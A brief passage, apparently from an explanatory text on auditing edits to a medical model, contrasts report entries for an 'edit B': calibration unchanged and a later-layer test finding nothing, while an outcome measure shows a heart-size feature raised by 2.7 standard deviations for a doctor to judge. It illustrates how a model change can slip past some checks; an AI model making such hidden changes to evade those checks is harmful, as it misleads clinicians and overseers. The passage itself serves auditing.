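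For edit B, the calibration entry would be "50th percentile before and after", and the later-layer test would find nothing. The outcome-measures entry would be "heart-size feature raised by 2.7 standard deviations", and the doctor would have to decide whether that increase is acceptable.
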